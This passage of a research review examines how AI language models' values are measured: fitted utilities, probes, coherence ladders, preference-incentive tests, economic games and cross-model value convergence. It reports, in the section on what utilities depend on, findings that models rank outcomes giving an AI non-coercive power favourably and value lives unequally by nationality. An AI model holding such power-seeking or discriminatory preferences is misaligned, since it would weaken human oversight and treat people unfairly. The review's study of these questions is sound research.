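Here, h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in one layer's hidden state, and the weights w and the constant b are the same for every outcome. The probe predicts the variance in the same way. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and tested how well its utilities predicted the model's choices.

The best probe did little better than chance on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three Llama models compared. Accuracy was higher for the 8-billion-parameter model and highest for the 70-billion-parameter one, where it came close to that of the ordinary fitted utilities. Probes on later layers generally predicted better than those on early layers.

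The probe reads each outcome in isolation, so information about the outcome's rank is present before the model processes any alternative, which choices alone can't show. This fits the idea that models have one utility per outcome better than the idea that they make up a reason for each comparison.

But a successful probe shows only that the hidden states contain the information, not that the model uses it to choose. Hidden states also encode how pleasant a description sounds, whether it involves money and how many people it affects, and a weighted sum of such features could predict choices well. To show that the model relies on this information, researchers have to change the hidden states and check whether its choices change. The result is also stronger if the probe is tested on outcomes it wasn't trained on, because a hidden state in a large model contains thousands of numbers, enough for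 a probe to memorise a separate utility for each of 500 outcomes.

### What the utilities depend on

A fitted utility doesn't reveal which features of the outcome produced it. One way to find out is to vary a feature in steps. Mazeika and colleagues did this for human lives, using outcomes in which different numbers of people from a given country survive a terminal illness. For each country X, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

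U(N) = a ln N + b

From two such curves, they calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. They call this an *exchange rate*. GPT-4o's was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A large exchange rate can come from a modest preference. If two countries have the same slope a, the rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their constants. If a is 0.3 and Δb is 0.69, the rate is ten to one. But with variances of 0.5, the model would choose the favoured country only about 75% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. The rate is large because utility rises so slowly with the number of lives that it takes many more lives to offset even a modest preference. The researchers dropped entities whose curves fitted badly and report very close fits for the rest, but a modest preference can produce a large rate even when the fit is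 close.

They also rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and correlated these ratings with the models' utilities. For non-coercive power, the correlation was moderate and positive, and it didn't depend much on capability. For coercive power, the correlation tended to be more negative in models with higher MMLU scores. Each analysis examines one feature at a time, so it can show that a feature matters or is related to one that does. Counting the dimensions within a model would require fitting many features together and checking how much of the utility they leave unexplained.

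### Position habits and changes of wording

Collecting answers in both orders prevents a habit of picking one letter from favouring either outcome. It doesn't remove the habit's other effects. Suppose a model's preference for x over y has a strength of d, and a habit of picking A adds b when x comes first and subtracts b when it comes second. The recorded preference is then

½ Φ(d + b) + ½ Φ(d − b)

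With d = 0.5 and no position habit, the model picks x 69% of the time. With the same d and b = 2, it picks x 99% of the time when x comes first and 7% when it comes second. The average is 53%, so a real preference looks almost like indifference. Some of the increase in confidence among more capable models may therefore come from weaker position habits rather than more definite preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit of favouring one letter as indifference because averaging over both orders improves the predictions. But averaging would also help if the habit were just a bias, because reversing the order would make the bias favour the other outcome by the same amount, cancelling its effect. The preferred letter also differs between models. In a sample of pairs where neither outcome received 70% of the pooled answers, GPT-4o often leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned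 strongly towards B.

The researchers made further checks on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini by fitting utilities again after superficial changes:

- They translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian.
- They altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They rephrased the question, for example as "Which of these choices would you select?"
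- They replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2.
- They put the question after long records of unrelated programming work.

They report high correlations between the utilities from the different versions. Changing the temperature also had almost no effect, with correlations above 0.99. Changing the number of answers per question mattered somewhat more for GPT-4o. In the programming test, they tracked seven outcomes as the record grew longer and found little drift.

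These checks make it unlikely that the rankings come from a quirk of one prompt or language. They are weaker evidence about how the model orders similar outcomes, because easy comparisons raise these correlations too. If two versions put the outcomes on the same six levels but order them randomly within each level, their full rankings still correlate at 0.97. The researchers use randomly generated utilities as a baseline, and these have no such levels, so almost any shared sense of good and bad would beat it.

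Even with these changes, the prompt asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer without describing the rest of that world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model can assume its own background. A model that believes cancer has already been cured, for instance, may see little value in the news of a cure. The prompt also doesn't specify whether choosing one outcome prevents the other. A model could consistently pick the more welcome piece of news in all seven languages, yet choose differently when picking one outcome means giving up the other.

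## Whether the coherence survives harder tests

*Incoherent Values?* takes many of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, changes each one in small steps and checks whether a model's choices follow the changes. The test builds on an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare. If someone prefers A to B, they should normally still prefer A after whatever made it attractive improves. For instance, someone who prefers a decent generator to a kayak shouldn't choose the kayak over an excellent generator.

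### Seven-step ladders

The researchers dropped outcomes with no clear better or worse direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus, and outcomes that vary only in amount, such as gifts of money. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome. Screening left 146 seven-step ladders, each with the original outcome in the middle.

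GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, checked the ladders in three ways. It compared every pair of steps in both orders, and its answers had to match the intended order at least 95% of the time. It sorted the seven shuffled steps, and its ranking had to match the intended order exactly. It also checked each pair of neighbouring steps ten times for any change besides the intended one. One hundred ladders passed all three checks.

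The third check was lenient. The researchers removed only the 22 of 146 ladders with strong evidence of a flaw and kept the 115 that were inconclusive. Only 9 were clean at every step, so at least 91 of the final hundred are inconclusive. If a step also changes something else that affects a model's preferences, the model can reasonably prefer the "worse" version.

In the main experiment, each step competed against 30 fixed outcomes from outside its ladder. Every pair got 20 answers, ten in each order, at a temperature of 0. The win rate is the share of answers that favour the ladder's outcome. The seven win rates against one fixed outcome form a curve, p₁ to p₇, and the main measure, *strict monotonicity*, is the share of curves that never fall:

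p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, each model produces 3,000 curves. The study covers 16 configurations because the researchers ran several models both with and without reasoning through the question before answering.

When the models compared two steps of one ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but only 59.5% of the curves never fell. That share ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

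Some falls reflect real contradictions. Suppose a model picks step 4 over the kayak and the kayak over step 5, but picks step 5 over step 4 when comparing them directly. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. The researchers conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. They think current models show regularities inherited from training data rather than coherent valuation.

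### What counts as a failure

The contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% is exaggerated because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole curves. A model that gets one of a ladder's 42 direct comparisons wrong still scores 97.6% on that ladder, whereas one fall fails an entire curve. The paper also counts the ladders on which a model made no mistakes in the direct comparisons, which make up 54.5% of the total across the 15 configurations tested this way. In the same configurations, 62.8% of the curves never fell.

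Some models still show a gap. GPT-5.4 without reasoning ordered 70 of the 100 ladders perfectly, but only 41.3% of its curves never fell.

The strict measure also ignores the size of a fall, so a curve fails if its win rate drops by even one answer in twenty. Suppose a model's true chance of picking the ladder's outcome rises by ten points at every step, from 20% to 80%. If its 20 answers at each step were independent draws, random variation would still make the win rate fall at least once in roughly three-quarters of its curves or more.

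The actual noise is probably smaller, since a model at temperature 0 should mostly repeat its answers. But then the 20 answers contain little more information than two, one for each order of the options. If a model prefers the ladder's outcome throughout but picks option A in both orders at one step, its win rate there drops from 1 to 0.5 and the curve fails. The researchers define two checks for noise but give no results for either. One resamples the answers to see whether chance could explain the drops, and the other counts only statistically reliable drops.

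A chooser with a coherent utility function can also fail this test. In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, each outcome's utility has a mean and a variance. Suppose the alternative has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, step 4 has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.5, and step 5 has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 2.0. The chooser picks step 4 over the alternative 84% of the time but step 5 only 78% of the time, although step 5 has the higher mean. The rate falls, but the chooser still favours both steps over the alternative and step 5 over step 4. A fall that crosses 50% is therefore much stronger evidence of incoherence than one that doesn't.

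Other curves pass too easily. If a model prefers a cure for a disease to a generator of any quality, all seven win rates are 0, so the curve never falls and it passes. That preference is sensible, but the curve doesn't show whether the model can tell a good generator from a bad one. A program that ranked outcomes by topic and ignored the differences between steps would pass on every curve.

To test whether the steps matter at all, the researchers used the *Jonckheere–Terpstra test*, which checks for a reliable upward trend in the individual answers. They found one in 77.2% of the curves, though this share may be too high because the test treats repeated answers as independent. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the lowest share, 58.0%, but the highest strict score, and the researchers note that its average curve is almost flat. Across the 16 configurations, the share of curves with an upward trend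 correlates with the strict score at about −0.54. Some of the models that look most coherent on the strict measure may therefore score well partly because their curves are flat.

The base version of GLM-4.5 shows the opposite pattern, with an upward trend in 87.4% of its curves even though only 10.1% never fall. The researchers attribute its low strict score to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but that explanation fits poorly with a test that detects only upward trends. Small reversals on the way up are a more likely reason. The researchers scored this model from its token probabilities instead of sampled answers, and exact probabilities would show falls too small to appear in a count out of 20.

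Two further measures allow for small reversals. *Isotonic regression* finds the never-falling curve closest to the observed one, and R² measures how much of the variation that curve explains. The average R² is 0.93, so most curves are close to monotone. But the researchers also fitted a never-rising curve and kept the better result, so a steadily falling curve scores well too, and a high R² alone doesn't show that the choices move in the right direction.

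The other measure is a prediction test. For each ladder, the researchers used 80% of the pairs to fit the equation

Pr(model picks the ladder's outcome) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ)

where t is the step, γ is a separate constant for each alternative, and σ converts the sum into a probability. They then predicted the remaining answers. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that the equation assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen answer that favoured the ladder's outcome than to one that didn't. It averaged 0.918, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the step labels. The steps improved the predictions reliably for 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and model.

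The models' choices therefore respond to the improvements, but not consistently enough to keep all seven steps in order against every alternative.

### Size and reasoning

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models are more coherent. The ladder study tested this within the GPT-5.4 family, which comes in three sizes. The table shows each measure first without reasoning, then with it.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with an upward trend | Ladders ordered perfectly in direct comparisons |
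|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 24% → 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 56% → 79% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 70% → 85% |

On the strict measure, the mid-sized model does best with or without reasoning. The researchers note that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, score about as well as the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But the scores in the last column of the table rise with model size, both with reasoning and without it. Whether larger models are more coherent therefore depends on whether the test compares the steps with each other or with unrelated outcomes.

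The effect of size is also hard to isolate in such a family. Developers often make small models by *distillation*, training them to imitate a larger model's outputs. A distilled model may inherit its teacher's preferences, so its results don't show what a model of that size would have learned by itself. The researchers suggest that distillation could make the smaller model more coherent than its teacher. Their experiment can't test this, since the three models may differ in many other ways.

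Reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 17 to 33 points in the GPT-5.4 family, 4 points for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron 3 Super, but lowered it by 9 points for GLM-4.5. For all six models, fewer curves had an upward trend with reasoning than without. Part of the gain may therefore come from flatter curves, because a model that reaches a firm view of the two topics by reasoning may give the same answer at every step. However, flat curves can't explain why the GPT-5.4 family also improved on the direct comparisons.

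The models' scores also differed by subject. With reasoning, an average of 89% of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. The researchers suggest this is because models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. That is plausible, but there was only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so a few badly written steps could produce the same differences.

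The two papers disagree more about what counts as coherent than about the data. Both find that models' choices are far from random and that a simple equation predicts many of the choices it wasn't fitted to. Mazeika and colleagues take a good fit on random pairs as evidence of a value system, while the ladder researchers want the ordering to hold when an outcome changes slightly. A model that sorts outcomes into a few coarse levels could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

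The two studies reach different conclusions about whether coherence grows with capability, but they covered different ranges of it. Many of the models that Mazeika and colleagues compared were far weaker than GPT-5.4 Nano. Both findings could be right if coherence rises steeply among weak models and then levels off. To settle this, researchers would need to run both tests on the same models, ideally a series that differs only in size.

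### New wording and new context

If a model's answer changes when the question is rephrased, the answer is weak evidence of its values. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested this early on in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, using about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The large models of the time were reasonably consistent, and at least as consistent as people on the comparisons that human participants also completed. Models changed their answers more on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

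Unlike a paraphrase, a new context can change what is at stake in a question. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' general principles with their decisions in particular cases. Economists call the first *stated preferences* and the second *revealed preferences*. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and paraphrased each one ten times. They then paired each question with concrete cases. In one, a nurse walks into a room and the model has to complete the scene with "she" or "he". Another case replaces the nurse with an engineer.

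They measured the deviation between the two as

D = |Pr(principle | context) − Pr(principle)|

where the second term is how often the model endorses the principle in general and the first is how often its decisions in the cases agree with it. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it in 53% of cases would have a deviation of 0.37. For GPT-4.1, the average ranged from 0.20 on questions of equality and fairness to 0.62 on questions of reciprocity. On one question about risk it was 1.0, a complete reversal.

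A model's choice in a specific case can differ from its general answer without contradicting it. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching cases, the model plays Peter or Kate and chooses between two dates. A model can answer that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman. The nurse and engineer cases are a fairer test, because a model that rejects stereotypes in general but writes "she" for the nurse and "he" for the engineer isn't following its own principle.

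Gu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Khan and colleagues found that models' answers about culture were inconsistent across prompts. Both findings are compatible with the stability that Moore and colleagues found, since a model can give the same answer to ten versions of a general question and still not apply that answer to a specific case.

### Asking for the point of indifference

A forced choice hides indifference, so researchers can instead ask what change would make two options equally good. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. Their six models judged the options on behalf of a person whose tastes the prompt described, so the results concern models' evaluations for someone else rather than their own expressed values. The same test of coherence would also work for those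 values.

They asked two kinds of question. One was how much the person would pay at most for an item. The other gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. If one utility function in dollars lies behind the answers, they have to agree. For items x and y at prices p and q, the price change should equal

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

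Suppose a model values one flight at $400 and another at $500, and the prices are $300 and $350. The first is worth $100 more than its price and the second $150 more, so the second could cost $50 more before it stopped being the better choice. If the model gives that limit as $120, no single set of values can reproduce both that answer and its valuations of the flights.

The researchers found large and persistent disagreements, especially between the two kinds of question. Random variation between calls doesn't explain them, because the researchers averaged repeated answers. A wrong assumption about how an item's value depends on features such as legroom or location doesn't explain them either, because the researchers let each item have any value.

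This is stricter than requiring a consistent ranking, because the distances between items must match as well as their order. People may not meet this standard either, and the researchers don't assume that people answer differently framed questions alike. But anyone who treats a model's utilities as quantities, for example by saying that it values one life as much as ten others, relies on those distances. The disagreement Ford and colleagues found suggests that such figures could change considerably when the questions are framed differently, though nobody has run their test on questions about lives.

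### Whether a preferred outcome motivates better work

A consistent ranking might still not influence what a model does when it isn't comparing outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by offering models rewards that the models had ranked high or low.

They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model ranked outcomes in four areas: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people from different countries, saving the lives of animals of different species, and political policies. The 28 fits predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and the worst predicted 88.9%.

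This reproduces the earlier finding that models rank such outcomes consistently, including outcomes that differ in the nationality of the people saved. It gives weaker support to the exchange rates between nationalities that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because the outcomes also differ in the number of lives saved. A model that preferred to save more lives would make many predictable choices regardless of how it valued each nationality.

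The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. In each of 8,400 comparisons, a model wrote two texts under prompts that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models, which were not shown the outcomes, judged which text was better, with the texts presented in both orders.

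The researchers ran three other contrasts with the same tasks to check whether the models could write better when something prompted them to, and whether the judges would notice. The first varied whether the prompt stressed the importance of performing well. The second varied whether the prompt called the model "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. The third compared a harmful outcome with no outcome.

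| Contrast | Text counted as the winner | Win rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Call for effort or none | Call for effort | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | "World-class" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A call for effort improved the work in 25 of them.

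The models had room to improve, because asking them for more effort produced better essays than the baseline prompt, while offering high-ranked outcomes did not. A larger utility gap between the two outcomes didn't help either. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. The researchers also found no effect when they repeated the task with reasoning switched on, so a lack of time to think about the outcomes doesn't explain the result.

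This is strong evidence that these utilities don't work as incentives for writing quality. The interval puts any effect at under four percentage points, compared with about 27 for a call for effort. Part of that larger effect may come from length, since the call for effort made essays, abstracts and reports longer and the judges tended to favour longer texts. But if the preferred outcomes had made models write more, judges who reward length would still have noticed.

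Models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the outcomes altogether. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and they removed outright refusals before the analysis. Some of the remaining texts may have been partial refusals. In that case the outcome still affected how well the models wrote, but the effect may reflect trained caution about harm more than the outcome's place in a utility ranking.

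The absence of an effect also doesn't mean that a model has no preferences. A conscientious translator works just as carefully whichever charity the client supports, and developers train assistants to do the same. Preferences might matter more when the task itself involves a choice. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. If this is right, a preference for saving people of one nationality could affect a model's advice on where to send aid without making it write a better grant proposal.

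Zhou and Ackerman infer from their result that apparently misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern. That follows for effort on writing tasks, but less clearly for a model that decides how to allocate money or medical care, because that task is itself a choice between outcomes. The gap they found also differs from the one in Contreras's study of 25 models, where the models' descriptions of their own style didn't match their replies. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, the utilities predict the model's further choices very well and fail only when the model has to do something other than choose.

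### Preferences estimated from games

In a game with another player, the model does have to choose, and its own gain can conflict with the other player's. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates the preferences of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B from such games and compares them with the results of 15 choice tests, ten adapted from earlier research and five new. In these tests, the models decide, for example, how to divide money between themselves and a stranger, or how much to give up for the climate.

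Each of the three games has two players, who each receive 10 tokens per round. In the *public goods game*, contributing tokens leaves a player with less but gives the partner more. In the *collective-risk dilemma*, both players may lose tokens if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold. In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, both draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Choices also help or harm an environment, which is scored separately and never adds to anyone's tokens. The model's partner is a program that follows a fixed rule, which the prompt describes.

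The researchers assumed that the model values an outcome according to

U = (1/10) { w[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y| + v E }

Here X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's earnings and E is the effect on the environment. The weights are w for money, e for dislike of unequal earnings and v for the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The partner's share of w is a.

For example, suppose contributing a token costs the model 0.6 tokens and gives the partner 0.8. If the model cares only about money (w = 1) and values both players equally (a = 0.5), the gain is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.1 tokens, so it should contribute. If it cares only about itself (a = 0), it loses 0.6 and should keep the token.

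A model may contribute little because it is selfish or because it planned badly, so the researchers estimated the weights together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making. In their basic rule, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected value and β measures how reliably the model picks better actions. They also allowed for short-sighted planning, discounting of later rounds, a habit of repeating the last move, and occasional random choices.

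Without any instructions about what to value, the models looked much less generous in the games than in the choice tests. All three gave the partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost no weight in any of the games. The environment also counted for less in the games, and inequality hardly mattered in either setting.

These differences showed up in the models' actual moves. The researchers used the weights from the choice tests to predict behaviour in the last round of each game, where there is nothing left to plan for. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. The gap was largest in the public goods game, where Muse and Qwen kept much more for themselves than their test answers suggested.

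The researchers gave the language models 23 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. Estimates of the money and environment weights generally agreed more closely between games than between the games and the tests. A model of behaviour fitted to one game also usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a benchmark based on the persona's priorities and perfect play.

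Even so, behaviour differed between games. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the estimated environment weight averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool resource dilemma, compared with 0.95 in the choice tests. The instruction was the same each time, so either the model applied it differently or the estimates were partly wrong about what caused the behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't fully separate preferences from errors in decision-making.

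The games aren't necessarily a truer measure of what a model values. A prompt with players, tokens and rounds may suggest that the aim is to earn as many tokens as possible, just as a question about giving to a stranger may suggest that generosity is the right answer. People also behave differently in a card game than at a charity collection. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they can't tell how much the wording affected the results. Rewriting the games as ordinary tasks, such as sharing a well between two farms, could show this.

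The researchers chose the equation before they collected any data, and it has only three adjustable numbers for each model, persona and setting, so the small number of weights isn't a finding either. Good predictions show that these three numbers are useful in games whose outcomes consist of two players' earnings and an environmental score, but not how many other considerations would affect the model's choices if the outcomes included them.

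## How far different models' values agree

A model whose choices fail the stricter tests of coherence still ranks the options it is given, and researchers can compare its ranking with another model's. The more similar the rankings are, the fewer differences between models a factor analysis can find.

### Comparing lists of utilities

Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's fitted utilities for the 500 outcomes as a list of 500 numbers. For every pair of models, they computed the *cosine similarity*, which has the same formula as Tucker's congruence coefficient but uses utilities instead of loadings.

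Suppose one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and −1. A model that gives them 2, 0 and −2 has a similarity of 1 to it, because only the proportions matter. A model that gives them 1, −1 and 0, which swaps the two worse outcomes, has a similarity of 0.5. Utilities have no natural zero, so each list should be shifted to average zero before the comparison. Otherwise, adding a large constant to both lists would bring the similarity of any two models close to 1.

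The more capable models, as measured by MMLU scores, had much more similar utilities than the less capable ones. The researchers also compared each model with its four nearest neighbours in MMLU score and found that utilities within these groups varied less as capability rose. They call this *utility convergence* and report that it holds across different classes of model.

Part of the trend may come from more accurate measurement of larger models' utilities. Two models with identical underlying utilities would have a similarity of only about 0.5 if random error made up half the variance of each fitted list, compared with about 0.95 if it made up 5%. Utility functions predict small models' choices less well, so the utilities fitted to these models are probably noisier, which would make the models look less alike even if they valued the same things. To check this, researchers could fit each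 model's utilities twice from separate answers and use the agreement between the two fits to correct for noise.

Easy comparisons raise the measured similarity between models as well as held-out accuracy. Some of the convergence may therefore show only that capable models understand the descriptions, and not that they agree much on harder comparisons, such as a carbon tax against a horse.

### Shared text or shared aims

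Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' values converge because developers pre-train the models on overlapping data. Large networks tend to develop similar internal descriptions of the world, and the researchers think the same may happen with value judgments.

But most developers also use post-training to make an assistant that is helpful, polite and unwilling to cause harm. If they all reward answers with these qualities, their models' values could converge even if the base models had little in common. Training one model on another's outputs would have the same effect.

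Mazeika and colleagues showed that further training can change a model's utilities considerably. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's answers to forced-choice questions. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Unlike most ordinary post-training, this training targeted preference questions directly, so the experiment shows only that post-training could make models' values converge.

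A crossed experiment would distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would take two base models pre-trained on different text and post-train copies of each in the same two ways. If models with the same base had more similar values than models with the same post-training, pre-training would be the main cause. The opposite result would make shared aims the better explanation.

A cheaper test needs only models that have already been trained. Developers train assistants on questions about harm and discrimination, but hardly at all on whether a kayak is a better gift than a cloud storage account. If models agreed about gifts as strongly as about harm, their developers' shared aims couldn't fully explain the agreement. Post-training might still explain it, because it narrows models' outputs on many subjects.

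### The political map

To compare models' politics, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 150 US policy proposals on topics such as healthcare, education and immigration. One was to abolish the federal death penalty. They also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and average party members. They ran one principal component analysis on the utilities of the models and the simulated politicians, and plotted the first two components. The first component separates left from right, and the models cluster tightly on the left.

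The simulated politicians help determine these axes, because the first component follows whatever varies most across everyone in the analysis. Suppose 15 politicians score −1 on a left–right scale, 15 score +1, and all 30 have the same score on animal welfare. Twenty models all score −0.8 on the same left–right scale, but half score +0.3 on animal welfare and half score −0.3. In the joint analysis, the left–right component accounts for 95% of the variance and the models look almost identical, whereas in an analysis of the models alone, animal welfare accounts for all the variance.

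The map therefore shows that the models lie close together compared with one model's portrayals of American politicians. It doesn't show that the models differ mainly on a left–right axis. The portrayals may also be too far apart, which would make the models' cluster look tighter by comparison. Song and colleagues and Han and colleagues both found that models exaggerate the differences between people on the left and right when playing them.

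A different list of policies could also change the axes. American parties disagree about most of the subjects on this list, so a left–right component was likely to come first. Proposals on zoning, animal farming or the regulation of AI might divide the same politicians differently. Mazeika and colleagues note that the axes have no predefined meaning, so the centre of the plot is the average of the politicians and models they included, not a neutral political position.

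### Models compared with countries

Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open, with about 95,000 people who took part in the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They put 242 of the survey's questions to the models and converted both the models' and the people's answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

They compared each model's cloud of answers with each country's cloud of respondents using the *2-Wasserstein distance*, W. With only one value, the formula would be

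W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the average of a cloud and σ is its spread. The version for ten values also adds a term for the averages to a term for the spread. The two most dissimilar countries are 0.484 apart, and most of the models are farther than that even from the country closest to them.

This is less extreme than it sounds, because a country's average leaves out the differences between its people. Two people in the survey are 0.527 apart on average. If someone always gave the same answers, their distance from a population under this formula would be the root-mean-square distance to its members, which would typically also be around 0.5. Many individuals would therefore also be farther from a country than any two countries are from each other.

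The models' average positions are still unusual. For a typical person, about half the squared distance would come from the population's spread, but for the models 91.9% comes from the difference in averages. Of the 22 models the paper lists individually, 20 are more than 0.527 from the human average.

Some of this distance may come from the scoring, because Zhang and colleagues' formulas don't include the centring that Rozen and colleagues used. The scores run from 0 to 1. If a tendency to give high answers raised all ten of a model's scores by 0.15, the model would move by √10 × 0.15, or about 0.47, without any change in its priorities.

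The labels are another weakness. Five language models decided by majority vote which values each question measures, and at least four of them were also among the models surveyed. All five labelled a question about the importance of friends as measuring stimulation and conformity, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. This may help explain why stimulation is among the top three values for 11 of the 12 closed models listed, and benevolence for only one. On Schwartz's own questionnaires, models usually put benevolence at or near the top.

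### Whether capable models are more concentrated

In Zhang and colleagues' own figures, closed models have a higher average dispersion (0.159) than open ones (0.110), although the researchers claim that the most capable models, mainly closed ones, form the tightest clusters. The closed average leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest dispersion of any model at 0.480. Including it raises the average to 0.186. Without either of the two Claude models, the closed average is 0.129, which is still higher than the open average.

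Dispersion is the size of one model's cloud of answers on a two-dimensional map, so it measures how much that model's answers vary, not how much different models agree. Two models could have tiny clouds at opposite ends of the map.

Comparing each model with people gives a better indication of agreement. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types and matched each model to the closest one. Nine of the 12 closed models match the same type, the 10.5% of people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction, but six of those nine come from OpenAI. The other six closed models split evenly between this type and one that scores high on power and very low on stimulation. Six of the ten open models share a type. These results are weak evidence that capable models from different developers converge on one set of values.

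The paper's introduction attributes the reported concentration to alignment training, while its discussion attributes it to pre-training, on the grounds that a network with limited memory has to compress many human views into general rules.

The paper's 18 pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models allow a small test of the first explanation. If post-training drew models towards one point, their distances from the human average should become more alike. On the two-dimensional map, those distances ranged from 1.3 to 7.1 before post-training and from 0.7 to 10.6 after it. Nine models moved closer to the human average and nine moved away, although Zhang and colleagues write that Qwen's post-training shifts values almost directly towards that average. The models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and maps of this kind distort distances, but these results show no sign that Qwen's post-training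 brought its models together.

### Agreement under one prompt

Two models that agree under one prompt may disagree under another. The 625 situations in Zhang and colleagues' survey combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. Social norms reliably shifted eight of the ten values, and hierarchy shifted six. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Telling models to reason step by step also slightly raised hedonism, by 0.056 on average, and achievement, by 0.047.

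The researchers then predicted, for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, whether a prompt would be enough to shift each of the ten values or whether it would take reasoning, fine-tuning or further pre-training. On a second dataset, 14 of the 20 predictions were right. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always predicting "prompt" would have done better. There is therefore little evidence here for a class of values that only retraining can change.

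In one demonstration, a prompt raised Qwen2.5 7B's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85 and changed its scores for the other nine values only slightly. Models that give similar answers by default may therefore still be able to express different values when prompted.

### Who owns the gold necklace

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly compared how many dimensions models' and people's judgments have. They wrote 42 property disputes. In one, A gives B some gold and B makes it into a necklace, with no agreement about who will own the necklace. Respondents divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the object belonged to each. They collected answers from 108 people in China and five answers per dispute from each of 24 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

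Similarity is the share of points that two respondents allocated the same way, so a 70–30 split and a 50–50 split have a similarity of 0.8. It averaged 0.829 between two models, 0.700 between two people and 0.698 between a model and a person. Models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, but models agree with one another considerably more.

This is partly because the models usually divided ownership more evenly than people did, and even splits leave less room for disagreement. If one person gives all the points to the goldsmith and another gives them all to the owner of the gold, their similarity is 0. Two models that split the points 60–40 in opposite directions have a similarity of 0.8.

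People formed distinct camps in 14 disputes, and in 11 of these the models shared a single view. In a dispute over a tent that a couple had used together, one camp gave the original buyer about half and the other gave the buyer everything. The models' answers centred on 70 points for the buyer, a position that neither camp held.

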